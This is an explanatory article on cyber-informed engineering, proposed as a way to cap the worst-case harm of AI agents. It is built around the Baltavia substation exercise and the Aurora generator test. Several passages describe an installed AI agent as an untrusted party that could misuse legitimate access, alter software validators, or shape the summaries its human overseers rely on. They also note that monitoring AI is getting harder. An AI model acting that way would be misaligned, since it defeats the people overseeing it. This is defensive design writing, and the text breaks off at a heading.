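# Bounding the worst-case harm of AI agents through engineered physical and procedural limits

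## What consequence-first engineering is and why it is proposed for AI agents

Consequence-first engineering is a way of designing hazardous systems that starts with unacceptable outcomes, such as a burst pressure vessel or a poisoned water supply. Engineers then change the design so that those outcomes cannot happen, or cannot grow past a known size, whoever or whatever causes them. The approach developed in refineries, power stations and other plants where one wrong command can kill people. Since 2025, engineers have also proposed it for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or machines with little step-by-step direction. It is attractive for agents because nobody has to know in advance how they will behave.

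### A vessel, its computer and its valve

A refinery might heat oil in a closed steel vessel. A sensor measures the pressure inside and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that controls equipment. The PLC compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, which an operator enters at a screen. It sends the furnace more fuel if the pressure is too low and less if it is too high, then reads the sensor again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. The computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology that handles payroll and email.

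Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, sort the digital threats to a control loop by which part of it they attack. An intruder can falsify the readings that go in, rewrite the logic in the controller, or alter the commands that come out. In each case the furnace may keep burning while the pressure climbs. Whether the vessel then bursts depends on the hardware, specifically on how far the furnace and its fuel valve can raise the pressure and how strong the steel is.

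A mechanical relief valve responds directly to pressure. A spring holds a disc over an opening in the vessel. When the pressure underneath overcomes the spring, the disc lifts and the contents escape through a pipe to a flare stack, where they burn off. The valve has no processor, memory or network connection, so there is nothing in it to hack. The spring can't be loosened by a stolen password or by a good argument, and the latter matters when the untrusted party is a machine that writes fluently.

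In *A New Approach to OT Cybersecurity*, Ginter asks readers who imagine working every day within the kill radius of a refinery's catalytic crackers whether they would rather have a relief valve or a longer password on the computer that controls the furnace. Most people choose the valve. Experts want the longer password as well as four valves, because corrosion and metal fatigue wear valves out. The valve is "unhackable" only in the sense that digital commands cannot reach it, so someone with a wrench could still tamper with it.

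### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in an order called the hierarchy of controls. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, applied it to digital risk at Idaho National Laboratory, the US Department of Energy laboratory where much of this work began.

Elimination ranks first and means removing the digital dependency or the function that makes the event possible. For the vessel, that could mean walls thick enough to hold the highest pressure the furnace can produce. Wright and Sachs rate elimination as the most effective measure but say that it is rarely possible. Substitution ranks next and replaces the dependency with something less likely to cause the event, perhaps a smaller furnace. They warn that a substitute can introduce new consequences.

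Engineered controls, such as the relief valve, come next. Wright and Sachs say the team must make sure that the control does not also depend on a digital mechanism. An emergency-stop button that only sends a request to the same PLC does not meet this requirement. Administrative controls, meaning policies and procedures, are cheap but weaker. Protective equipment, such as a blast wall, is at the bottom because it shields people from the event without changing the event itself.

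Lampe and Gold give a small example of moving up this ladder. Many newer variable-frequency drives, which set a motor's speed, take their settings from a software tool, so anyone who compromises a maintenance contractor may be able to change them. An engineer can instead buy a drive with physical switches on the unit, or install a plain motor starter that has no speed setting. Lampe and Gold admit that the switches are not foolproof, but an intruder would have to be in the plant to change them.

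### Hard, software and procedural limits

With an untrusted agent, it also matters what the agent would have to do to get past a limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vessel can hold 40 bar and its relief valve opens at 38 bar. The PLC's program rejects any setpoint above 30 bar, and plant rules require two engineers to sign before anyone edits that program.

The valve is a hard limit, meaning one set by physics or by a device that the agent cannot reprogram or command. The refusal inside the PLC is a software limit, which holds as long as nobody who wants to exceed it can edit the program. The two signatures are a procedural limit, which depends on people or institutions following a rule. Signers get tired, and they rely on whatever summary they are given, which an agent may have written.

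Ginter says that over the past decade plants have replaced most of their mechanical safeguards with safety instrumented systems, which are separate sets of sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down when it leaves its safe range. These systems are cheaper and more reliable than the mechanical devices, but they run software, and all software has defects. Critics of consequence-first engineering say that returning to springs and governors would be a step backwards, and Ginter considers the criticism valid.

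Ginter proposes redesigning the digital device, using as an example a rooftop solar inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid. In the latest models, one circuit board runs all the software, which handles the Wi-Fi connection, sets the output voltage, cuts the power when the local grid is down because repair workers may be touching the wires, and shuts the inverter off if it overheats. An intruder who takes over that software can both set a wrong voltage and disable the overheating shutdown, and the inverter may catch fire. Ginter would move the safety software to a second, cheap processor. Only that processor would have wires to the safety-critical parts, and its link to the first processor would be too simple to carry an attack. The worst an intruder who controls the Wi-Fi processor could then do is stop the inverter from reporting its output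 or make it ignore a remote order to disconnect.

Whether a limit is hard depends on who is trying to get past it. Both processors run software, but the limits on the safety side are hard for an agent confined to the Wi-Fi side and ordinary software limits for the engineer who loads the safety program.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these categories. Conklin's *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation* defines engineered controls as design features that remove avenues of attack or limit the consequences, and contrasts them with firewalls, encryption and patching, which protect data and networks. But Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report on a database of such controls, includes some that act at the "algorithmic" level as well as the physical, and an algorithm in a PLC is a software limit. Lampe and Gold acknowledge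 that engineers can write control logic that tolerates false inputs, but that an attack on the logic itself still defeats it.

Proposals for AI are loose in the same way. The Digital Twin Consortium's *Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls for "hard boundaries", meaning that no code path lets a medication dose exceed protocol or lets a building controller disable fire safety. It also calls for a separate step that validates every action before execution. This is sounder than monitoring alone, but it is still a software limit unless the validator sits somewhere the agent cannot alter.

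### The worst-case bound

*On the Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* (Lampe, 2024) starts from the traditional formula in which risk is likelihood multiplied by consequence. Most security measures, such as passwords and access roles, lower the likelihood but don't reduce the consequence if an intruder gets past them. Consequence-first measures are meant to control impact "independently of likelihood".

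A little notation makes this exact. Let *A* be the set of everything the agent is able to do, including long sequences of actions and things it might do by mistake. For each course of action *a* in that set, let *h(a)* be the harm of a stated kind that follows, under the least favourable conditions the designers allow for. The worst-case bound is the largest of these harms:

*B* = max *h(a)*, over every *a* in *A*

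Expected harm weights each outcome by the probability *p(a)* that the agent brings it about:

*E* = Σ *p(a)* × *h(a)*, summed over every *a* in *A*

The probabilities add up to one, so *E* can never exceed *B*, whatever the probabilities are. The bound therefore suits an agent that nobody fully understands, because an engineer can work out *B* without knowing *p*.

A hypothetical example shows how *E* and *B* differ. Suppose an agent running the furnace has a one-in-a-million chance each year of bursting the vessel, which would cause $300 million in damage, and causes no other losses. Then *E* is $300 a year and *B* is $300 million. A monitor that catches nine out of ten dangerous commands cuts *E* to $30 but leaves *B* unchanged. A relief valve that turns the burst into a day of flaring and lost production, costing $200,000, cuts *B* to that amount. If the one-in-a-million estimate was too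 low by a factor of ten thousand, which is plausible for a new model or one that an attacker has taken over, *E* with neither safeguard rises to $3 million a year, but *B* with the valve is still $200,000.

Designers can lower *B* by shrinking *A*, for instance by not connecting the agent to the furnace, or by shrinking *h*, as the valve does. The set *A* corresponds to the agent's authority, meaning what it can change in the world. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, Koelemij (2026) attributes the risk to this authority and not to the agent's capability, meaning what it can work out.

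The bound *B* does not limit how often harm occurs, so an agent that lifted the relief valve every afternoon would stay within *B* and still ruin the business. Consequence reduction may also fail to work as planned, as may conventional security, so Lampe treats the two as complements.

The valve can also fail, so strictly speaking *B* holds only if it opens. If each valve sticks once in a hundred demands, and the failures are independent, all four of the experts' valves stick together once in a hundred million. Real valves stick together more often than that, because the same corrosive vapour reaches all of them. These odds depend on metallurgy and maintenance, not on the agent's intentions, unless the agent also schedules the maintenance.

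The most serious limitation is that a calculated bound covers only the harms and paths that its designers listed, so the true worst case may be worse. The relief valve caps pressure, but it doesn't help if the agent overheats the vessel until the steel weakens and fails below 38 bar, or pumps the vessel empty so that the outside air crushes it. It also does nothing to prevent theft of the plant's designs. Anderson, Benjamin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering*, warned that an attack may bypass the original design and that "unanalyzed pathways may exist" to an unsafe state. Idaho National Laboratory has since reported that traditional hazard analysis often falls short in identifying digital threats.

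### From nuclear plants to a national strategy

Relief valves long predate computers, but the name cyber-informed engineering (CIE) dates from a June 2015 paper by Anderson and a colleague at Idaho National Laboratory. In March 2017 Anderson and colleagues described it as a framework of eleven elements for nuclear and radioactive-material facilities, where designers were adding digital systems to a traditionally analog environment. Anderson's group assumed that an attacker might compromise any digital component at some point in its life. They also pointed out that simply duplicating a component gives little protection, since an attack that works on one controller works on an identical one with little extra effort.

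Congress then directed the Department of Energy to produce a national strategy. The department published the *National Strategy for Cyber-Informed Engineering* in June 2022, with contributions from energy companies, manufacturers, standards bodies, universities, laboratories and government agencies. Wright and Sachs describe the strategy as having five strands: raising awareness of CIE, including it in engineering education, building up its body of knowledge, applying it to existing infrastructure, and applying it in federally funded research on future energy systems. By then, the eleven elements had become twelve principles, including consequence-focused design and engineered controls.

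The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy recommended carrying this out. Idaho National Laboratory then published its *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* in September 2023. The guide consists mainly of questions for each phase of a system's life and is written for engineers who design physical plant, not software engineers. The laboratory has a separate four-phase method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), for a single organisation's most critical functions.

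General security standards have been slower to adopt the idea. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the catalogue of security controls that federal bodies use. In *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a presentation NIST hosted in May, Lampe (2026) was still pointing to a gap in that catalogue and the need to define engineering controls.

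### The case for applying it to AI

Micah Steffenson, who manages research on cyber-enabled sabotage at the same laboratory, based the case for this approach on advances in AI in the 2026 article *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. Steffenson argues that defenders have caught up with attackers' new techniques for three decades only because the gap stayed small enough to close. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Attacks that once took a state's resources and months of reconnaissance are now quicker to mount and within reach of far more people. Steffenson grants that Project Glasswing, the coalition of technology and security firms that Anthropic launched in response, may buy time, but still regards a purely digital defence as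 a losing race. Steffenson proposes engineering the most catastrophic failures "out of digital reach", so that the consequences stay bounded however sophisticated the attack, but does not want plants to disconnect wholesale or give up digital defence.

Steffenson does not show that attackers gain more from AI models than defenders, who can use the same models to find and patch flaws first. But the case for hard limits holds as long as the outcome of that race is uncertain and some functions cannot be allowed to fail even once. Steffenson gives no figures for the claim that redesign is becoming competitive on cost as digital defence gets more expensive. The methods on offer are the laboratory's own, and Steffenson concedes that the most exposed operators have the strongest short-term reasons to stay connected.

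Steffenson is concerned with attackers, but an agent that a plant installs itself poses the problem more directly, because the plant has given it the passwords. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that the adoption of AI in American critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. The fallback is to monitor the agent and stop it before it causes harm, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

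None of this establishes that the approach will transfer to AI agents. A pressure vessel has a rated strength, a short list of ways to fail and a relief valve with a spring that somebody can set. Nobody can list everything that an agent might do if it sends email, moves money and writes code, and some of the harms it could cause have no obvious unit of measurement. The industrial record is therefore worth examining case by case to see which of these harms people can cap without trusting the agent.

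## The Baltavia substation: the method step by step

*Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), from Idaho National Laboratory, teaches consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) through a story set in an invented country. It follows a fictional electricity company through all four phases of the method, from deciding what it must not lose to changing its wiring and routines. The story draws on the cyberattacks that cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016.

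In January 2017, Baltavia wants to sell electricity to western Europe. Five substations, where high-voltage lines meet, form a ring in the west of the country. Three of them have lines to the European market, and Baltavia can export at full capacity only when all three are working. Each has circuit breakers, large switches that connect the substation to the lines or cut it off.

The company recently installed new battery systems at these three substations. The batteries power each substation's own equipment, including the relays that detect faults, the communications gear and the mechanisms that open and close the breakers. If the batteries run flat, nobody can monitor or operate the substation remotely, and recharging them can take up to 24 hours. A crew needs at least three hours to travel to a substation and set up, and the company can cover only a few sites at once because it has cut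 its field staff to save money.

### Phase 1: choosing the outcomes that matter

Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell a team to begin by assuming that its adversary already has physical and digital access, knows every password, understands the equipment, and has the tools and engineers to misuse it. Under these assumptions, the team can't cross an event off its list on the grounds that the firewall would stop it. An AI agent that a utility installed in its own control room could have the assumed access on its first day.

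The team then writes down how much damage the organisation can tolerate and which of its systems the study will cover. Together these make up the boundary condition, a sentence that separates tolerable events from intolerable ones. Freeman and colleagues give the example of an outage in a company's transmission system that costs more than one million dollars to repair. Baltavia's boundary condition is the loss of a single critical substation that keeps exports below full capacity for six hours or more. Its managers think an outage of two hours or less would also put the export deal at risk, but that they and government officials could probably save it.

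Next the team lists events that would cross the boundary. Freeman and colleagues recommend considering accidents, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as known cyberattacks, then dropping any events that nobody could cause digitally. They suggest looking for chokepoints, such as the gas pipeline that feeds a power station; devices that a company has installed at every site, because one flaw would affect them all; and automation that does what staff could not do fast enough by hand.

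To rank the events, the team scores each one on six criteria:

- Area is how much electricity supply or how many customers the event affects.
- Duration is how long the outage lasts.
- Breadth is how widely the company has deployed the technology under attack, and so how much work repairs would take.
- Integrity is whether the owner could trust the system again after restoring it.
- Safety runs from a risk inside the fence to possible loss of life.
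- Cost runs up to a loss that could bankrupt the organisation.

Every criterion gets 0 for no effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium or 5 for high. The team multiplies each value by a weight, usually between 1 and 3, and adds up the results:

Score = α × area + β × duration + γ × breadth + δ × integrity + ε × safety + ζ × cost

In the example that Freeman and colleagues work through, area, duration and breadth have a weight of 3, integrity and safety 2, and cost 1. The event is a real failure, not an attack. During the commissioning of a power plant, an interruption in the power supply knocked out the control system. The pumps that should have kept oil flowing to a steam turbine did not start, and the turbine wrecked itself as it slowed down. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. The team gave area 1, because the utility could supply its customers in other ways, duration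 5, breadth 3, integrity 3, safety 1 and cost 3:

3×1 + 3×5 + 3×3 + 2×3 + 2×1 + 1×3 = 38

The highest possible score with these weights is 70, so the event rates 54%.

Baltavia's team uses only breadth, duration and integrity, with weights of 1, 3 and 2, which makes the highest possible score 30. The team compares four events, each at one critical substation.

| What the intruder does | Breadth | Duration | Integrity | Weighted score |
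|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the breakers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cuts communications, so that the company has to send a crew | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Opens the breakers and disables servers at the control centre | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Drains the batteries unnoticed, then opens the breakers | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

The battery event scores highest, so it becomes the high-consequence event, CCE's term for an outcome that someone could cause digitally and that the organisation has judged it cannot tolerate. Any positive weights would give the same order, because each row of the table scores at least as high as the row above it on every criterion. The battery event is also the only one that clearly crosses the boundary condition, because no other event has a duration score of 5 (six hours or more).

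On a longer list, where one event lasts longer and another is more dangerous, the order would depend on the weights, and a weighted sum can understate the harm that matters most. Suppose an event kills several workers but causes no outage or other loss. With the weights from the turbine example, it scores 2 × 5 = 10 out of 70, or 14%, far below a wrecked turbine that hurt nobody. Freeman and colleagues say that an organisation whose main concern is safety can raise the safety weight to 3, but the fatal event then scores only 15 out of 75, or 20%. A team that regards any death as intolerable would do better to give safety a separate threshold. In Baltavia the team marked safety as not applicable, so an outage that killed people would have scored no higher than the same outage without deaths.

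Freeman and colleagues also let a team change the weights or drop a criterion after seeing the scores, and ask it to write down its reasons. A team that dislikes an expensive answer can still use these changes to avoid it.

### Phase 2: finding what the function depends on

In Phase 2, the team collects a large number of documents. It starts with the components that would have to misbehave for the event to happen and works backwards through drawings, manuals, access lists, suppliers, contractors and emergency procedures. The aim is what Freeman and colleagues call "perfect knowledge", the detailed understanding of a process that normally only its owner has. They point out that the file would be an excellent guide for an attacker, so the team has to decide how to protect it before collecting anything. They still think it is more dangerous not to collect the information, because the weaknesses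 exist anyway.

The team is looking in particular for "unverified trust", places where the organisation relies on a person, device or connection without an independent check. The laboratory applies the phrase to the remote-access connections that intruders exploited in Ukraine in 2015. Baltavia has a similar connection for engineers on call at night. The network accepts an engineer's laptop because it holds a valid certificate, even if someone else controls it.

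The battery system contains two more examples. Its controller both manages the charging and reports on the batteries' health, so an intruder who takes over that one device can drain the batteries while the control room sees nothing wrong. The charger has two supplies of alternating current to protect it against an ordinary fault in one of them, but both depend on the substation's connection to the transmission lines. An intruder who opens the breakers cuts that connection, which isolates the substation and also stops the batteries from recharging.

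Both weaknesses come from how the company has connected its devices. Each device works as its designers intended, so there is no software flaw for a supplier to patch. This part of CCE seems the most useful for AI agents, because an agent with legitimate access can also cause harm without exploiting a flaw.

### Phase 3: what an adversary would need

In Phase 3 the team plans the attack as an attacker would. For each device on the path to the event, it works out how someone could reach the device, what they would have to do there, and when. It also lists the attacker's "critical needs", which are the documents, software, equipment and access that the plan requires, and notes the easiest place to get each one. If a model number appears both in a confidential drawing and on the manufacturer's website, the team records the website as the source.

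Baltavia's team finds that the attacker would need diagrams of the substation and its breakers, the settings of the battery controller, and the company's procedures for maintenance and remote access. Most of these documents are on one internal file server. Product manuals are free online, and anyone can buy the manufacturers' configuration software. An AI agent with permission to search that server to answer routine questions would already have access to most of what the attacker needs.

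In the team's scenario, the batteries drain for twelve hours without an alarm. When the breakers open, too little charge remains to run the substation. Operators who try the obvious response, closing the breakers from the control room, damage the weakened battery cells and make the outage worse.

No team can list every route to such an outcome, so Freeman and colleagues tell the team to look for a point that every route has to pass through. They compare the possible attacks to the branches of a tree and this point to the trunk. At Baltavia, the trunk is the draining of the batteries, the only one of the four events that keeps the substation down for six hours. If the batteries stay charged, it matters much less how the intruder got in.

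However, the trunk is only as reliable as the list of events behind it. Freeman and colleagues describe the Phase 3 scenarios as possible approaches, not a complete set, even for a substation, which is far simpler to survey than the work of a general-purpose agent.

### Phase 4: removing the effect

CCE divides the remedies into protections and mitigations. A protection makes the event impossible to cause by digital means. A mitigation helps the organisation detect an attack, respond to it or recover from it. Protections come first, and Freeman and colleagues illustrate them with a storage tank filled by a PLC-controlled pump. If an overfilled tank is the high-consequence event, engineers can install a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid gets too high. Even an intruder with complete control of the PLC then can't overfill the tank.

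The laboratory's main recommendation for Baltavia is to remove remote network access to the battery controller. The control room could still monitor the batteries through electrical contacts wired to an alarm, which carry a signal out but no command in. This puts a hard limit on what any person or machine can do remotely. The laboratory also accepts a separate, dedicated network for the same purpose, but this is weaker because it depends on nobody ever joining the two networks. In either case, someone in the substation with a laptop could still change the controller's settings.

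A second recommendation is to move at least one of the charger's two supplies to a point on the transmission system beyond the breakers and switches that the substation's controller can operate. No command to that controller could then cut off both supplies. This is a hard limit for an agent confined to one substation, but an agent at the control centre that can also operate breakers elsewhere in the ring might still be able to cut the relocated supply.

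Several other measures are software limits, although the laboratory's wording can make them sound firmer than they are. It proposes "hard-coded range limiters", which would make the substation's controller reject values outside a set range, and firewalls that pass only the types of command the company uses. These limits hold as long as the agent can't reprogram the controller or the firewall. The laboratory therefore advises the company to stop engineers from configuring the controllers remotely, which would make the range limits harder to change.

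The procedural limits look weakest. The laboratory suggests that an operator read the battery voltage from a local display at fixed times, such as every hour, and follow written instructions if it is out of range. A voltmeter with no network connection would give a true reading even when the battery controller reports a false one. But somebody has to be there to read it, and Baltavia's crews are three hours away because the company has saved money on staff. The recovery plan also depends on a crew. It includes a mobile battery or generator that could power the substation's controls during repairs, which would certainly shorten an outage, but only after a crew had brought it. The laboratory also proposes a voltage alarm wired to a notification controller in the substation, which would alert the control centre over a dedicated network. This is more realistic because it needs nobody on site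 until something goes wrong.

Where a protection is impossible or too expensive, the company can fall back on detection, using the list of critical needs from Phase 3 to decide what to monitor. If the attack requires the battery controller's settings, the company can raise an alarm when someone opens that file without a reason. Freeman and colleagues would also treat a missing shipment of critical parts or an attack on a supplier as a warning sign. Such alarms make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't change the worst case.

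The laboratory says that if Baltavia does not isolate the battery controller and check the batteries independently, complete mitigation is "not likely" as long as anyone has digital access. The exception would be if the company replaced its automated controllers with purely electromechanical devices, but it would then lose the faster, more efficient fault response for which it had just bought the controllers.

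Even with the batteries protected, an intruder could open the breakers. By the laboratory's scores, the worst remaining event would be the one that also disables servers at the control centre, with 22 points and an outage of two to six hours. That is within the boundary condition, so the method succeeds by its own standard, but the margin is thin. The company estimates that resolving a problem at one site takes at least three hours, and its managers never said whether the export deal could survive an outage of four or five. The measures lower the worst-case bound *B* from about a day without the substation to somewhat under six hours.

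### A catalogue of engineered controls

A team in Phase 4 has to think of remedies, and most security specialists have more experience with firewalls than with float switches. Idaho National Laboratory's *Engineering Controls Database*, a public dataset dated January 2026, gives examples of engineered controls and explains what they are, how they differ from information-security measures, and how to build them into a design.

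Conklin sorts engineered controls into six families, and Baltavia's measures illustrate most of them. *Restrict* controls, such as cutting the battery controller's network connection, remove the avenue of attack. *Recognize* controls, such as the wired voltage alarm, reveal that something is wrong. *Resist* controls, such as the relocated power supply, limit how far an incident can degrade the system. *Redirect* controls, such as an operator correcting the charger's settings by hand, steer the system back towards normal. *Restore* controls, such as the mobile battery, shorten recovery. *Reconfigure* controls change the system after an incident so that a similar one does less damage.

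The families describe a control's purpose, not its strength, so a designer who wants to bound an AI agent still has to ask whether the agent could alter each control. A grouping by Lampe and Gold is more helpful for that question because it is based on what the control is made of. Engineers can replace digital logic with a physical mechanism. They can also add a physical mechanism alongside the digital one, either requiring both to agree or keeping the physical one as a fallback. A third option is a physical boundary that backs up the software limit, as the float switch does for the tank. Lampe and Gold also mention sensor voting, in which the system acts on a reading only if two out of three sensors agree. A forged signal from one sensor is then not enough, but the vote itself usually takes place in software.

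Lampe and Gold also say that engineered controls are difficult to scale, because engineers often design them for one situation. Engineers can find a float switch in a catalogue, but somebody who knows the tank has to decide how high to mount it. This makes the approach slower and more expensive to spread than a software patch, which can reach thousands of sites overnight.

### The programme's record and cost

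CCE began in 2016 as a research project funded with $300,000 of the laboratory's own money, according to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), an article the laboratory published. After years of finding and closing vulnerabilities in energy systems, the researchers had concluded that nobody could patch them all. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security encouraged them to try the method with a company, and they chose the utility Florida Power and Light. They studied the utility's systems as an attacker would, then identified engineering changes to stop an attack from spreading through the whole network.

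The programme has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that $20 million of that came in 2018. Oberhaus counts more than 35 training and security engagements with large American utilities and defence sites, and 11 companies licensed to use the method. The funding averages a little over $1.1 million per engagement, but this is not the price of an engagement, because the funding also paid for developing the method, some engagements may have been mainly training, and the total excludes what the utilities spent on staff time and new equipment.

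Idaho National Laboratory now offers the method in two tiers, described on its current programme page, *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*. In the first, the laboratory and the Department of Energy support the engagement directly. In the second, which is self-driven, organisations do the work themselves after training. The second tier would appeal to a small water company that could never get the laboratory's specialists, but it depends more on the judgement of people who are new to the method.

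CCE's use is much better documented than its effectiveness. Oberhaus calls the Florida pilot a success and says that it fundamentally changed how the company operated its digital systems, but gives no measurements. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, an awards entry, calls the method "transformationally effective" in pilots with a large electric utility and a national security platform, also without data. The most specific result in Oberhaus's article comes from a natural gas company. A team examined thousands of miles of pipeline for ways an attacker could deprive power stations of gas, and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. This is good evidence that the method can focus a company's attention, but the article does not report whether the company then made the changes or whether they would hold.

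No independent evaluation of outcomes appears to have been published. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Knowledge Hub*, which collects documents from the wider cyber-informed engineering programme, lists guides, workbooks, analysis tools and a "Benefits Quantification Methodology", but no study that compares sites before and after taking part, or with sites that did not. This is partly understandable, because companies have good reason not to publish their weak points. Serious attacks on any one utility are also rare, so years without a disaster are weak evidence that the method works.

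Other evidence would be easier to collect. An engineer can test a protection directly by commanding the pump to overfill the tank and checking whether the float switch cuts the power. It is harder to show that a team has picked the right events. The laboratory could give a second team the same plant without showing it the first team's list, then publish how much the two lists overlap without naming the company. It could also report how many of the recommended protections its clients built. After more than 35 engagements, the lack of even anonymous figures like these is a real weakness in the case for CCE.

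### Does ignoring likelihood waste money?

Phase 1 of CCE ranks events by how bad they would be, with little regard for how probable they are, which would trouble most risk managers. A company could spend its whole budget defending against an elaborate attack that nobody will ever attempt, while ordinary criminals lock its billing system every other year. In Baltavia, opening the breakers alone is easier than secretly draining the batteries first, and presumably more likely, but the method gives it a score of 6 and sets it aside.

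The laboratory's researchers reply that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network they choose to target. If so, estimating the chance of a break-in adds little, and the money should go where a break-in would do the most damage. Attackers also choose their targets for a reason. Someone who wants to ruin Baltavia's reputation as an exporter has good reason to prefer the longest outage, so in a deliberate attack the worst event may also be one of the more likely ones.

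Likelihood matters again in Phase 4, when a team chooses among remedies. Freeman and colleagues tell the team to consider whether attackers have already used a technique and how difficult the attack would be. They also call for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before any change to the plant, partly because the change may bring new risks. They describe CCE as a form of triage for threats that ordinary security precautions can't address. On that reading, CCE was not meant to decide how much a company spends on protecting its billing system.

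This answers the objection for a few functions whose failure an organisation could not survive, but it doesn't show how much to spend on protecting them. A cost-benefit analysis still needs a probability, though a rough one is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protection costs $20,000 a year and would prevent a $60 million loss. It pays for itself if the event has more than a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening each year ($20,000 / $60 million). The managers only need to know whether they are confident that the true probability is below that figure.

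One part of the laboratory's reply is different for an AI agent. An agent that fails by accident isn't aiming for the longest outage, so we have less reason to expect the worst event to be among the likelier ones. But its behaviour may shift each time the developer updates the model, which would make last year's record a poor guide to next year's probability. The break-even figure of one in 3,000 doesn't change with these updates, because it depends only on the price of the protection and the size of the loss.

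## The Aurora generator test: damage through permitted commands

Opening the breakers was the mildest of the four events in the Baltavia exercise. Reclosing a breaker at the wrong moment can do far more damage. Idaho National Laboratory, where CCE later began, demonstrated this in March 2007 by wrecking a large diesel generator in a test called Aurora.

### What the laboratory did

Aurora was meant to show that a cyberattack could break machinery without malicious software, using the equipment and programming already in place, and that an attacker could use protective equipment to cause the damage. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer who later worked on the countermeasure, describes this purpose in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020). He writes that the national laboratories' many hacking demonstrations between 2004 and 2006 had not persuaded industry executives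 that control systems needed better security. The laboratory first tried the idea on a small electric motor in 2006, according to Weiss's *18 years later* (Control Global, 2025).

The full-scale test took almost a year to plan and three minutes to carry out, according to *Aurora*, Waltman's article on files that the Department of Homeland Security released in 2014. The generator weighed 27 tons, but its output of 2.25 megawatts was small by grid standards. A coupling joined it to the diesel engine that turned it, and a breaker connected it to the grid. A protective relay, a small computer that measures voltage and current, operated the breaker. The testers used a laptop to make the relay open the breaker, then close it again after the generator had drifted out of step with the grid.

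*Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) describes the video of the test that CNN broadcast in September 2007. The generator jolts more than a dozen times, pieces of the coupling fly off, and white smoke fills the room. Instruments reportedly recorded torque (twisting force) up to five times normal. The test damaged fourteen of the diesel engine's sixteen cylinders, and the engine was scrapped. Monitors on the surrounding grid recorded no noticeable effect.

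### Why the moment of reconnection matters

Voltage on the American grid rises and falls sixty times a second. Engineers measure position within each cycle as an angle, with 360 degrees in a full cycle. Before a generator connects to the grid, its voltage has to peak at almost the same instant as the grid's. When a breaker disconnects the generator, the engine keeps driving it without the grid's load to slow it, so the generator speeds up and its voltage moves ahead of the grid's. Within a second, it can be a third of a cycle, or 120 degrees, ahead.

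Suppose both voltages have the same peak value *V* and the generator is ahead by an angle *d*. If *θ* is the grid's position in its cycle, the voltage across the open breaker is:

*V* sin(*θ* + *d*) − *V* sin *θ* = 2*V* sin(*d*/2) × cos(*θ* + *d*/2)

The cosine never exceeds 1, so the difference peaks at 2*V* sin(*d*/2). This peak is 0.17*V* when *d* is 10 degrees and 1.73*V*, about ten times as much, when *d* is 120 degrees.

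When the breaker closes, this difference drives a current through the generator's windings and the lines. The current is proportional to the voltage difference divided by *X*, the combined reactance (resistance to alternating current) of the generator and the lines, so it also grows about tenfold. The current creates a magnetic field that wrenches the generator's rotor towards alignment with the grid. The heavy engine at the other end of the shaft can't change speed that quickly, so the shaft and coupling twist.

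A simplified model that ignores electrical losses gives the peak torque, in scaled units:

*T* = (*V*²/*X*) × (sin *d* + 2 sin(*d*/2))

The first term is the steady pull between generator and grid. The second is a brief oscillation, which occurs because the current in a coil cannot change instantly.

| Angle *d* | Peak voltage difference, as a multiple of *V* | Peak torque, as a multiple of *V*²/*X* |
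|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 2.60 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The voltage difference is largest at 180 degrees, but the steady pull is zero there, so the torque is greatest at 120 degrees. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, also gives 120 degrees as the worst case. It reports that engineers accept a mismatch of 10 to 20 degrees, and that the maker of one protective device treats 40 degrees as the limit.

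EPRI also identifies a case in which physics alone caps the damage. Manufacturers must build generators to survive a sudden short circuit at their terminals, which produces a torque of *V*² divided by the generator's own reactance. Reconnection at 120 degrees can produce up to 2.6 times that torque if almost nothing lies between the generator and a strong grid. But if the lines and transformers in between have more than about 1.6 times the generator's own reactance, even the worst reconnection puts no more torque on the shaft than the short circuit. This is a hard limit on the torque that an agent can cause if it controls only the breakers on a single long line, though the generator can still lose some of its working life with each jolt.

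### How realistic was the test?

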